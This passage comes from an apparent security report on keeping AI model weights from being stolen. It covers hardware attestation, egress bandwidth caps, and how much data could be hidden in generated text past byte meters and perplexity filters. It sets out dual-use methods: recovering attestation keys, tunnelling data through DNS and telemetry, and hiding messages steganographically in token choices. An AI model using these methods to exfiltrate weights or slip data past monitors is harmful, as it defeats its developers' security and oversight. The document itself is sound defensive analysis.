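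2. When the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The server asks the key service for a challenge, a random number that is good for one use.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the challenge, the software's fingerprint and a temporary public key. It signs with a secret key that should never leave the hardware.
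5. The key service checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn its approval of that chip, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the fingerprint is on the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only this running copy of the software can open it. The server decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering requests.

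Someone who steals a storage drive gets encrypted data without the key. If an attacker replaces the serving program with one that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key service refuses the request. Replaying an old statement from an uncompromised server also fails, because the statement contains the wrong challenge.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that this technology was an important next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use on GPUs in mid-2024. For its use at SL4, RAND requires that the hardware resist physical attacks, that the key encrypting the weights originate inside the protected area and exist nowhere else, and that the protected area run only signed code that has been audited in advance and outputs nothing except the model's response.

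RAND's condition about the key is stricter than the usual arrangement, in which a separate service holds a copy. Someone who takes over that service, or can add a fingerprint to its approved list, can get the key without defeating the chips' security. Changes to the list therefore need the same two-person approval as changes to the serving code.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Developers increasingly have to apply this procedure on hardware they don't own. Some customers, including governments that want to keep their data within their borders, insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. Once the weights are there, a contract may forbid copying them, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it.

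In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a developer uses it to specify the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets those conditions, through an exchange much like the one above. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. Withdrawal can prevent further decryption, but it can't retrieve a copy that someone has already made.

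The public demonstration is weaker evidence than the description might suggest. It runs the key service and the protected workload together in one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder key and synthetic evidence instead of evidence from a real chip. All 91 checks in a separate test suite pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so they show only that the code follows its own rules. Anyone planning to rely on the code has to test it again on the machines they intend to use.

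OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an Nvidia H100 GPU and servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the exchange works than the demonstration was, but it doesn't show how well the exchange would withstand a determined attacker. The company calls the release a developer preview, which seems fair.

### Costs and physical attacks

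A GPU calculates at nearly its normal speed in protected mode, because the data inside it doesn't need encrypting at each step. The delay comes mainly from moving data between the GPU and the computer's main processor, since the machine has to encrypt it on one side and decrypt it on the other. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown below 7 percent for most typical language-model queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts, which involve more calculation for every byte that crosses the link. These tests used models that fit on a single GPU. A frontier model spread over many chips has more links to protect, so its slowdown could be different.

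Physical attacks are a more serious concern. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet protect against them. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used the recordings to recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, including keys for signing attestations. An attacker needs physical access to the server to install the device, which is difficult to get in a well-guarded data centre but easy for a dishonest customer or hosting company. The Weight Custody Manifest is supposed to protect developers against both of these parties.

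A stolen signing key is especially damaging because the thief can sign a statement describing an approved server and send it from an unprotected machine. The key service would accept the statement because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the key. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after somebody discovers the theft, and by then the thief may have the weights.

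For this reason, operators who use attestation still need locks and guards. A key service might also reject attestations from machines outside the operator's buildings, though the operator would then need an independent way to know where a machine is. RAND's proposal for SL5 goes further, with purpose-built devices that hold the weights inside a tamper-proof enclosure and have no function for outputting them. RAND said in 2024 that these devices still needed to be developed.

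### When the approved program has a flaw

Attestation has another limit, which better hardware wouldn't remove. The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. If version 12 of the serving software has an undiscovered bug, every server running it will still produce the correct fingerprint and receive the key. An attacker can then send a request that exploits the bug and run instructions inside the protected area, where the weights are already decrypted. The fingerprint is computed when the software loads, so it doesn't change during the attack.

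Confidential computing mainly protects the weights from people outside the serving program, such as the cloud company's administrators or someone who has taken over another part of the machine. It gives much less protection against a malicious request, which enters the program the same way as any other request. To defend against such requests, the operator still depends on strict formats, separate decoders and a serving program small enough for people to check thoroughly.

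This also affects how many defences an operator can claim to have. RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and counts a layer as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. Encrypted storage and a hardened serving program amount to one layer against malicious requests, because an attacker who takes over the serving program gets decrypted weights without having to attack the encryption. A limit on outgoing data can still stop that attacker, provided the operator enforces it on a separate device that the serving program can't control.

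## Egress limits: capping the data that leaves the cluster

An attacker who has taken over an inference server still has to get the weights out of the cluster. Operators make that harder with destination rules, which restrict where data may go (for example, only to the gateway), and volume limits, which cap how much may leave (for example, 300 gigabytes a day).

A destination rule stops a thief from uploading the weights to a rented server, but not from receiving them through an ordinary customer account. A volume limit covers that route too. Some stolen data still gets through, but the limit can make stealing the full weights take months or years.

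### Where data may go

Many networks let a machine contact any address on the internet. According to *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, companies often leave outgoing traffic open to avoid breaking programs that depend on outside services. Under a default-deny rule, a firewall instead blocks every outgoing connection unless its destination is on an approved list.

An inference server needs to reach only the gateway, the storage that holds the weights, the key service and a machine that collects logs. All of these can sit inside the operator's own network, so the server's list of allowed destinations needs no internet addresses. The gateway needs to reach customers, and the machines that browse the web for AI agents need to reach websites, but neither has to hold weights.

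AWS recommends routing all internet-bound traffic from a company's separate networks through one central firewall. A proxy can add a finer check by inspecting the full address and type of each web request before contacting the site on the program's behalf. An operator can then let an agent's machine read a site without letting it upload files there.

These rules also hamper an attacker before any theft starts. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a popular web framework in December 2025, several groups began trying to exploit it within hours. Attackers who get in this way typically open an outgoing connection to receive instructions, and a default-deny rule blocks that connection.

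A rule that lets data leave the cluster for a cloud company's storage service can also let it reach an attacker's storage, because all the company's customers use the same service. AWS prevents this with a rule at the storage service's private endpoint that rejects any operation on storage that doesn't belong to the operator's organisation. Anthropic lists a similar control that keeps weights from being written to storage outside its security perimeter.

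Ownership alone is a weak test, though. A thief could copy the weights to company-owned storage that hundreds of office laptops can read, then send them to the internet from one of those laptops. The operator therefore has to draw the boundary around the cluster and treat the rest of the company as outside it.

### Outgoing traffic other than answers

Servers send out a lot of data besides answers. The operator can switch off each kind of this other traffic, keep it inside the cluster, or give it a small allowance that counts towards the overall limit.

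Crash dumps are the most dangerous kind of diagnostic data. When a program crashes, the machine may save a copy of everything the program had in memory so that engineers can find the fault. On an inference server, that memory contains decrypted weights. Some software sends dumps to its maker automatically. An operator can disable the automatic upload, have engineers examine dumps on machines inside the cluster, and let only a short error report in a fixed format leave the cluster.

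Logs can be as large as the answers if they include the full text of each conversation. The gateway already has that text, so the inference servers don't need to send it out a second time. Detailed technical logs can stay in the cluster, with only totals sent out.

Telemetry, the readings such as temperature and load that operators use to monitor their machines, could be used to smuggle out a model's weights even though each reading is tiny. If each of 10,000 servers reports 20 four-byte readings once a minute, the total is 1.15 gigabytes a day. A thief who replaced every reading with a piece of the 3.6-terabyte example model would need more than eight years to steal it. If an engineer changes the interval to once a second, the total rises to 69 gigabytes a day and the time falls to 52 days. Changing the interval therefore deserves the same review as changing the limit.

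Data can also leave the cluster through name (DNS) lookups, which are easy to overlook. Before a computer contacts example.com, it asks a name server for the matching numerical address. That request may be forwarded to a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data encoded in made-up names under it. AWS warns that lookups through its standard DNS service bypass its network firewall, and it sells a separate filter for them. An inference server that contacts only a few fixed machines can use a local list of addresses and make no outside lookups.

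A serving cluster does not need to send out backups of the weights, because the developer keeps a master copy elsewhere and a replacement server can load the model again. Customers' records need backups, but the operator can make those on the gateway's side of the boundary.

Downloading software mostly brings data in, but each download starts with an outgoing request, which can contain arbitrary text. Staff can avoid these outgoing requests by placing checked and signed packages on a server inside the cluster, where the other machines can get them. A clock inside the cluster likewise removes the need to get the time from the internet.

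The remaining traffic comes from administrators. Their commands and the replies take up little space, but the same connection can usually copy files of any size. The connection needs its own small data allowance, with a separate, slower procedure for the rare cases when someone has a good reason to move a large file.

### The minimum time for a theft

If the weights take up *W* bytes and the cluster can send out at most *R* bytes a second, the time *t* to copy them over the network satisfies

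$$t \ge \frac{W}{R}$$

The inequality applies to every attack that uses the network, including ones nobody has thought of. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing models' answers, applies the same reasoning to the total data leaving a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

The table below shows the minimum times to transfer one terabyte of weights. The last column shows the volume of plain-text answers the same connection could carry, at about four bytes a token.

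| Permitted rate | Data per day | Minimum time for 1 TB | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 1,080 TB | 80 seconds | 270 trillion tokens |
| 1 gigabit a second | 10.8 TB | 2.2 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.08 TB | 22 hours | 270 billion tokens |
| 10 megabits a second | 108 GB | 9.3 days | 27 billion tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 10.8 GB | 93 days | 2.7 billion tokens |
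| 100 kilobits a second | 1.08 GB | 2.5 years | 270 million tokens |

The top row shows the most traffic that AWS's firewall can handle in one of its data centre zones. At that rate, a firewall that restricts destinations but not volume would let a terabyte go to a permitted address in little more than a minute. The lower limits further down the table slow both theft and legitimate work. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends setting the limit to the minimum that legitimate work requires, and counts this among the simplest and most effective defences.

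The minimum time a thief needs to copy the weights out depends on whether the operator caps the rate or the daily total. Suppose answers average 300 gigabytes a day but run at twice the average rate in the busiest hour. A rate cap has to allow for that hour, so it permits 600 gigabytes a day and leaves 300 that a thief could use without delaying any customer. A 3.6-terabyte model could leave in 12 days. A daily cap of 330 gigabytes leaves only 30 to spare, which raises the time to 120 days. A thief who took more would crowd out customers' answers, and somebody would probably complain. The operator can use both caps, since a daily cap alone would let a thief send the day's whole allowance in one burst.

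This calculation assumes that the stolen data travels alongside the answers. A thief who hides it inside them needs no spare capacity.

Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which every message leaving the inference server must match an incoming request. A compromised server then can't send data on its own. To get data out, someone outside has to keep submitting requests through accounts that the operator can check and close.

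The inequality depends on conditions that are easy to break. *R* has to include every exit at every site the attacker has entered, so an unmetered backup connection would invalidate the calculation. *W* has to be the size of the smallest copy a thief would find useful, which may be much smaller than the original file.

In his essay on upload limits, Greenblatt suggests that operators make slow theft even harder by regularly shuffling the weights. Many of a model's internal parts can be reordered very quickly without changing its answers. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle don't fit together, so the thief has to either undo each shuffle on the server, which may attract attention, or send out considerably more data.

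### Greenblatt's calculation for GPT-6

The most ambitious kind of limit would keep everything the cluster ever sends out smaller than the weights. Even a thief who controlled every outgoing byte for the model's whole life would then end up with an incomplete copy. Greenblatt worked out in 2024 whether this could be possible for GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect:

1. He assumed that GPT-4's weights took up 10¹² bytes after compression. Each new generation would use 100 times as much computing power for training and have ten times as many weights, so GPT-6 would take up 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes.
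2. For an obviously large amount of use, he imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. That makes 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens.
3. If the operator could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 10¹³ bytes.

The answers would then amount to a tenth of the weights. To check the second step, he started from Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 produced a tenth of those, and output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would generate about 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months. This is a quarter of the estimate based on books, so that estimate wasn't unreasonably low.

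Greenblatt also had a more general reason to expect the two quantities to stay fairly close. Research on the best use of a fixed training budget suggested about 20 training tokens per weight. If a company expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it was trained on, it would probably have made sense to spend more on training a better model. He concluded that generated tokens would exceed training tokens by a factor of ten or a hundred at most, and might well be fewer.

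Under his assumptions about compression, that range is too wide to show whether the scheme works. A 16-bit weight takes as much space as 160 tokens compressed to 0.1 bits each, so the scheme works as long as the model generates fewer than 160 tokens per weight over its life. A model that generates as many tokens as it read in training, 20 per weight, stays well below that limit, but one that generates ten times as many, 200 per weight, exceeds it.

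Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that such a scheme could, relatively cheaply, force thieves to defeat the data centre's physical security. He gave a 60 percent chance that serious work on compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He was most uncertain about the ratio of generated tokens to weights, which depends on figures that AI companies keep private, and was also "radically uncertain" about compression. No security expert had reviewed the essay.

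The figure of 0.1 bits per token was optimistic. His colleague Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token in a small test, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up as much space as the weights.

### Traffic since then

Rinberg and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2025. In their example, an attacker could extract a 1,000-gigabyte model in 1.25 days under a limit of 800 gigabytes a day. A commenter objected that a provider has many data centres and could set a lower limit at each, so the theft might take more like ten days.

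One of them replied that traffic was growing too fast for this to help much. Google's services processed about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and about 1,000 trillion in July. If a tenth of those were output and each took two bytes, Google was sending out some 7 terabytes a day, or 700 gigabytes per site if spread evenly across ten data centres. A lower limit per site also stops helping once the attacker has broken into several sites, which is easier if the sites all run the same serving software, with the same bugs.

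Traffic has continued to grow. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's developer API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026 (about 46 trillion a day), up 40 percent in three months. At this pace traffic doubles in roughly six months, so an operator who sets a limit at twice the current traffic has to raise it within that time. Each doubling of the limit halves the minimum time needed to steal the weights, unless the weights grow as well.

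For Greenblatt's question, a single model's traffic is more useful than a company's total. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Neon, one of Google's newest models, reached that total by 4 December, 16 days after its launch. That is an average of 6.25 trillion tokens a day. Most of these were presumably prompts, which don't have to leave the cluster. If a tenth were output, as in the 2025 estimate, Neon generates about 625 billion tokens a day, or 114 trillion in six months. Greenblatt projected 200 trillion for GPT-6, so he was roughly right about traffic.

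He was probably wrong about size. He expected 100 terabytes of weights, whereas a model with a few trillion weights takes up only several terabytes. Google doesn't publish Neon's size, but if it matched the 3.6-terabyte example, the calculation would go like this:

- As plain text, Neon's output would come to 2.5 terabytes a day. It would exceed the size of the weights in a day and a half.
- At 1 bit per token, the output would be 78 gigabytes a day and would take 46 days to match the weights.
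- At 0.1 bits per token, it would be 7.8 gigabytes a day, and would take 461 days. If traffic grew by 40 percent a quarter, this would fall to about nine months.

These figures depend heavily on the guess that a tenth of the tokens are output, and they leave out people who use Neon through Google's own apps. Still, they suggest that a popular model can't stay under a lifetime cap without very strong compression. With that compression, the cap might last for much of the time the model is among the best. To steal the weights this quickly, a thief would also have to use every outgoing bit, leaving none for customers.

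A lifetime cap suits an expensive model with few users much better than a cheap, widely used one. Greenblatt expected his scheme to work less well for cheaper models because companies deliberately make them small and then generate enormous amounts of text with them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* therefore proposes stricter limits for more capable models. It has the strongest model exchange only a few bits with a weaker one, which writes the full answer for the customer.

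### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these egress bandwidth controls as preliminary. They were among more than 100 new security measures, many of which followed established practice elsewhere, but the company considered the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

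To set egress limits, Anthropic's staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, and the company reported that this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Its security systems can block transfers that use an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also saw the limits as preparation in case it might one day have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

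The controls were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", and its later report on Claude Mythos Preview repeats the wording. This claim is weaker than the 2025 goal, and neither passage shows that the company has reached that goal. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the August edition again lists egress limits among ten controls. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without indicating which.

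None of these documents gives the rate limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. A company has a reason to keep the limit secret, since a thief who knows it can stay just below it. But a low enough limit should work even if the thief knows it, and the public would learn much more from an approximate minimum time for a theft than from the current descriptions.

Anthropic also sells access to its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires these partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. It names many of these controls, including access approval and audit logs, but not limits on outgoing bandwidth. The list isn't exhaustive, so the partners may have such limits, but the inequality holds only if every site with the weights has them.

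### The SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard calls for a hardware cap on the data leaving each Weight Enclave, which goes further than a software limit. The cap comes under SC-7(10), a control on preventing exfiltration adapted from a NIST catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They also want monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic, but the cap should hold even if that monitoring fails.

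The draft lists the specific rate thresholds as an open question and leaves each organisation to set them according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

The draft also assumes that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and it calls for other controls where they aren't. This assumption seems reasonable for the draft's sealed network, which serves only staff and internal experiments. A public service that sends out 2.5 terabytes a day from a 3.6-terabyte model clearly doesn't meet it, at least not without heavy compression. The same hardware could still slow a theft from such a service, but it couldn't provide the guarantee that the draft aims for.

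SC-7(10) also requires regular exfiltration tests. An operator could try to send out a file of random numbers as large as the weights and check that the transfer stops where it should. The test should include the connections for logs and administration, where a forgotten exception is most likely.

### Enforcing a limit in hardware

A compromised inference server can't change a limit set on a separate network switch, but the switch's software can have bugs and someone can steal its login. Greenblatt therefore wants the upload cables to be physically incapable of sending the weights quickly.

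The simplest way to cap outgoing data is with a slow link. If the transmitter at the end of the cable can't send more than 100 megabits a second, no software can make it go faster. A fast port set to 100 megabits is less secure, because anyone with the right login can change the setting. However, common network equipment comes in speeds that differ by factors of ten, so a slow link gives only a rough limit. A service that needs to send 300 gigabytes a day is too large for a 10-megabit link, but a 100-megabit link allows more than three times what it needs. If every other defence failed, an attacker could copy the 3.6-terabyte model out through the 100-megabit link in a little over three days.

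A one-way link, or data diode, removes outgoing capacity from connections that only need to bring data in. The sending end of the fibre has a light source and the receiving end has only a sensor, so data can't travel back. Manufacturers sell data diodes mostly for industrial and government networks. An operator could use them to bring in prompts, software packages and new versions of the model.

Most internet connections rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, which a one-way link prevents. The sender instead has to repeat the data or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors. But removing confirmations also reduces outgoing traffic, since a cluster that receives far more data than it sends would otherwise send many of them.

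Meters allow finer control than slow links. A splitter in the fibre diverts part of the light to a second fibre, where a meter can count the outgoing data but cannot alter it. Several splitters can feed the independent monitors that Greenblatt proposes. He would keep some of these monitors off every network and give them only a display for guards to read.

A meter on a split fibre only measures traffic, so either someone has to respond to the reading or a simple circuit has to cut the power to the transmitter when the count passes the limit. The circuit is faster, but a faulty meter or an attacker who deliberately used up the day's allowance could then take the service offline. Letting traffic through when the meter fails gives an attacker a reason to break the meter. Thiergart and colleagues face a similar problem with encryption devices that stop all traffic when they fail, and list the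 design of backups for them as an open question. A public service could split its traffic over several links, each with its own meter and cut-off, so that one fault stops only part of it.

The operator also has to count all the data it sends out, including message headers. With very strong compression, the headers can use more bits than the answers. Greenblatt imagines a message that carries ten tokens for each of 128 users. At 0.1 bits per token, the contents come to 128 bits, while standard internet headers add at least 320. He therefore assumes that the operator would design its own, much more compact message format.

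A compromised server could also encode data in the timing of its messages, which a byte count would not include. Greenblatt thinks an operator could keep such channels negligible, though perhaps only if the computers that operate the cable remain uncompromised. Those computers could release messages at fixed intervals, which would remove most of the server's control over their timing. His design also calls for thick walls with a metal lining that blocks radio signals, and for guards to search everyone who leaves the data centre, because a person with a storage drive can carry out in a minute what the cable would take months to send.

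## Why counting bytes does not measure what generated tokens can carry

An egress meter measures how much data leaves the cluster, but not whether that data contains pieces of the weights. A thief who controls an inference server can hide pieces of the weights in answers of the usual length and format, sent to an ordinary customer. These answers break no destination rule and add nothing to the day's traffic.

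An operator can check most other traffic against a description of what it should contain. For example, a temperature reading has to fall within a plausible range, and a software package has to match its signature. But nobody can list a model's permitted answers, because the model produces new text each time. Two customers who ask for a summary of the same report will usually get different but acceptable summaries.

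That freedom lets the thief hide data. Suppose exactly eight answers to a question would pass as honest. By choosing which one to send, the thief can give an accomplice one of eight messages, or 3 bits of information, whether the answers are ten words long or ten thousand. The amount of hidden data depends on the number of acceptable answers, which a byte meter doesn't measure.

### One answer measured in three ways

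At four bytes per token, an answer of 500 tokens (about 375 words) takes up 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, which is roughly what a meter on the cable records. Rinberg and colleagues assume the same size for an average message.

Plain text is a wasteful way to send tokens, though. The server could send each token's number in the vocabulary instead. With the 100,277-token vocabulary in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, each number takes log₂ 100,277 ≈ 16.6 bits, so the answer shrinks to about 8,300 bits.

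This still treats every token as equally likely, when most tokens in a sentence are easy to guess. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after the guessing. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the earlier example of a three-token vocabulary, the probabilities at temperature 1 were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which gives an entropy of 1.20 bits. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.58 bits. At temperature 0.5, the most likely token takes a larger share of the probability and the entropy falls to 0.64 bits. If the next token were certain, the entropy would be zero.

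A compression program can exploit this by using few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. In experiments from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a small language model adapted to the topic of each conversation predicted real chatbot text at 1.37 to 1.45 bits per token. At that rate, the 500-token answer takes roughly 700 bits.

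| Measure | Bits per token | 500-token answer | Whose hidden message it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 16,000 bits | A thief whose answers nobody checks |
| Token numbers | 16.6 | 8,300 bits | A thief who has to send valid tokens |
| Predicted text | about 1.4 | about 700 bits | A thief whose answers have to look like the model's own |

If nobody checks the answers, the thief can replace them and use every byte for stolen data. Ordinary customers would complain about receiving gibberish, but an accomplice with a customer account wouldn't. The 700-bit figure applies to a thief who wants the answers to pass as the model's normal output, and who can therefore choose only among answers the model might plausibly have written.

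For typical text, 700 bits is probably somewhat too high. The compressed size of text equals its entropy plus extra bits for the compressor's prediction errors, and the small model predicts the text less accurately than the model that wrote it. Without the adaptation to each topic, the same text compresses to roughly twice the size. The ratio between the rows of the table is also approximate, because the per-token figures come from different vocabularies, and the small model's has only about 32,000 entries.

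The number of bits per token also varied a lot around the average. Role-play was the most predictable topic in the main dataset, at 0.75 bits per token, or about 370 bits for the example answer. Creative writing needed 1.64 bits per token, or 820 bits. In a second collection of conversations, general chat needed 2.0 bits per token, or 1,000 bits.

A thief can also use conversations that carry more data than average. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an outside accomplice can choose the prompts and settings, including the temperature. If the accomplice asks for 500 random digits, any string of 500 digits is a good answer, so the answer can carry 3.3 bits per digit, or about 1,660 bits in all. An operator can cap the temperature but can hardly forbid requests with many good answers, since these include most requests for stories.

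For the cluster that sends out 300 gigabytes of plain-text answers a day, 700 bits in every 16,000 comes to 13 gigabytes a day. A thief who tampered with every answer could send out the 3.6-terabyte example model in about nine months, compared with 12 days if every byte were usable. A busier service gives less protection. Google's Neon model produces perhaps 625 billion output tokens a day, which could hide 109 gigabytes at 1.4 bits each. At that rate, a thief could send out a model of the example's size in 33 days while the byte meter showed normal traffic.

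### How much a thief can hide in theory

The entropy limit follows from Claude Shannon's 1948 proof that no method can compress data, on average, into fewer bits than its entropy. Suppose a thief could reliably hide 1,000 random bits in answers with an entropy of 700 bits. The accomplice could then compress those answers to about 700 bits and later recover all 1,000 hidden bits from them, which Shannon's theorem rules out. Rinberg and colleagues use this argument to set an upper limit on how much any method can hide, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

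Trying to exceed the limit also leaves traces. If the most likely honest answer to a prompt normally turns up once in 1,000 tries, a thief who packs too much data into the answers will make it turn up less often than that for at least some hidden messages. An operator who collected enough answers could notice the difference.

Below the limit, a thief can hide data very effectively. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem as two prisoners planning an escape while a warden reads all their letters. The warden punishes them for anything that looks like code, so encryption alone won't help. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) that, if one-way functions exist, prisoners who share a secret key can hide messages in letters that no efficient test can distinguish from innocent ones. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically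 impossible to reverse, and ordinary cryptography depends on them.

In a longer version from 2009, Hopper and colleagues showed that one-way functions are also necessary, and that their method hides nearly as much as any equally general method could. They assumed the warden knows both the method and the exact probability of every innocent letter. An AI company is in the same position, because it owns the model and can compute how likely each answer was. To detect a well-hidden message, it needs more than these probabilities, such as the random numbers the server should have used, which checking answers by replay relies on.

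The general method suits a sender who can only draw innocent samples without knowing their probabilities, but the work doubles with every extra bit hidden in a block of text. Hiding 20 bits in one block takes about a million samples. Hopper and colleagues proved that no method limited to drawing samples in this way can avoid this growth.

A compromised inference server can hide data in the tokens it generates by using the probabilities it already computes for every possible token. In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) used those probabilities to hide messages in text from language models, as a tool for people living under censorship. They proved that a censor can't distinguish the result from the model's ordinary output. Tokens with higher entropy can carry more hidden data. In a sentence about Cretaceous carnivores, the word after "Tyrannosaurus" is almost certainly "Rex", so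 it can carry almost none.

Meteor guarantees only that its text looks like model output. A censor may notice that this differs slightly from human writing, which matters to a dissident but not to a weight thief, because all the normal answers in a serving cluster are model output.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), one recent method hides data using nearly all of the available entropy without changing the model's probabilities. But Pang and Bai (2026) point out in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* that text from large language models tends to have low entropy, which severely limits how much it can hide. A defender can therefore treat the entropy of the answers as a realistic estimate of how much a skilled thief could send, and expect less hidden data from models with more predictable output.

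Meteor requires the recipient to run the same model as the sender. The accomplice doesn't have the weights yet, which seems to help the defender, but Rinberg and colleagues don't want to rely on this. The accomplice may already have a smaller model from the same service, or may have trained an imitation that is accurate for a narrow set of prompts. The general method of Hopper and colleagues requires only that the recipient have the key. An accomplice without the model would probably receive data more slowly, but it isn't clear by how much.

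### Filters that look for strange text

A pattern filter searches answers for suspicious features, such as long strings of digits. It will catch someone who pastes raw weights into an answer, but not someone who turns the numbers into words first. Rinberg and colleagues consider such a filter trivial to deploy but easy to evade.

A perplexity filter is harder to evade. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If encoding the text with the model takes *b* bits per token, the perplexity is 2 to the power *b*. Chatbot text at 1.4 bits per token has a perplexity of about 2.6, as if each token were chosen from two or three equally likely options. Tokens picked at random from the vocabulary of 100,277 would typically have a perplexity above 100,000.

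Adam Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), proposed running a small language model over everything that leaves the inference servers and blocking or flagging text with a high perplexity. The filter takes little compute compared with running the main model. It can also run after the servers send their answers, so customers don't have to wait for it.

We can calculate how much a filter that blocks answers would help. Suppose it stops any 500-token answer that takes more than 1,000 bits to encode with the small model. Every answer that passes then has a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$ under that model. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most $2^{1000}$ different answers can pass. A thief choosing among them can convey at most 1,000 bits, compared with 8,300 for 500 arbitrary tokens. This limit holds even if the thief has a copy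 of the filter.

But the operator can't lower the threshold much further. Legitimate answers average around 700 bits, so a threshold of 700 would block a large share of them. The filter stops crude leaks, but a thief who hides data in text that the model might well have written stays below any threshold that honest customers would tolerate.

One commenter on Karvonen's proposal argued that compressing the answers is strictly better than testing them with a filter. The filter and the compressor rely on the same predictions, so a compressor can shrink any answer that passes the filter. The operator might as well compress the answers and put a hard limit on the compressed size, which is easier to enforce securely. This seems right if the thief controls the whole data centre. Karvonen replied that the filter works best against someone who controls only some of the machines, and that an operator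 can run it before compression.

He also thought an operator could tolerate many false alarms. If the filter let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, a thief would need 20,000 days to send out a 2-terabyte model. However, 100 megabytes is only one part in 3,000 of the 300 gigabytes a service sends each day. Customers have honest reasons to ask for unpredictable text, such as passwords or test data, so the share flagged could be higher. At 1 percent, the same theft would take less than two years.

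Wartime censors also sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, in case one held a secret. An AI company could do something similar by having a second model, on a separate machine, reword every answer. Most of the methods described so far depend on the exact tokens and wouldn't survive rewording. The closest evidence on what would survive comes from watermarking, which marks text so that a detector can later recognise where it came from. According to Rinberg and colleagues, even the best watermarks designed to survive editing carry about 1 bit for every 128 bits of entropy. At that rate the example answer would hold five bits.

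Nobody has proved that a thief couldn't do better, for instance by hiding data in the choice and order of facts, which rewording preserves. Hopper and colleagues showed that hidden messages can survive a warden's changes if those changes are limited enough. Rewording also requires another model run for every answer, and it would ruin computer code and exact quotations.

### What else a byte meter misjudges

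Some services can return the model's probabilities along with its tokens. Suppose a service returns 20 probabilities for each token, and a thief can alter the last six digits of each without anyone noticing. Each digit can carry 3.3 bits, so the thief can hide about 400 bits per token, or 200,000 in the example answer, nearly 300 times what the text can hide. A byte meter overstates the amount of hidden data because it counts 8 bits for every digit. An operator who estimated the risk from the entropy of the text alone would leave out this data entirely. Rounding the probabilities to two digits removes most of this capacity.

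Many models also write long intermediate reasoning that customers don't see. If the reasoning stays inside the cluster, a meter on the outside connection correctly excludes it, but a meter between the inference server and the gateway counts it and overstates what leaves. But a service might give customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with their next question. Encrypted data looks random, so no filter can distinguish it from stolen data, and 5,000 tokens' worth could carry 160,000 bits. The byte count is then about right, and the entropy of the visible answer is far too low an estimate of what could leave. The operator can avoid the problem by storing the reasoning on its own systems and giving the customer only a short reference number, which the gateway should choose.

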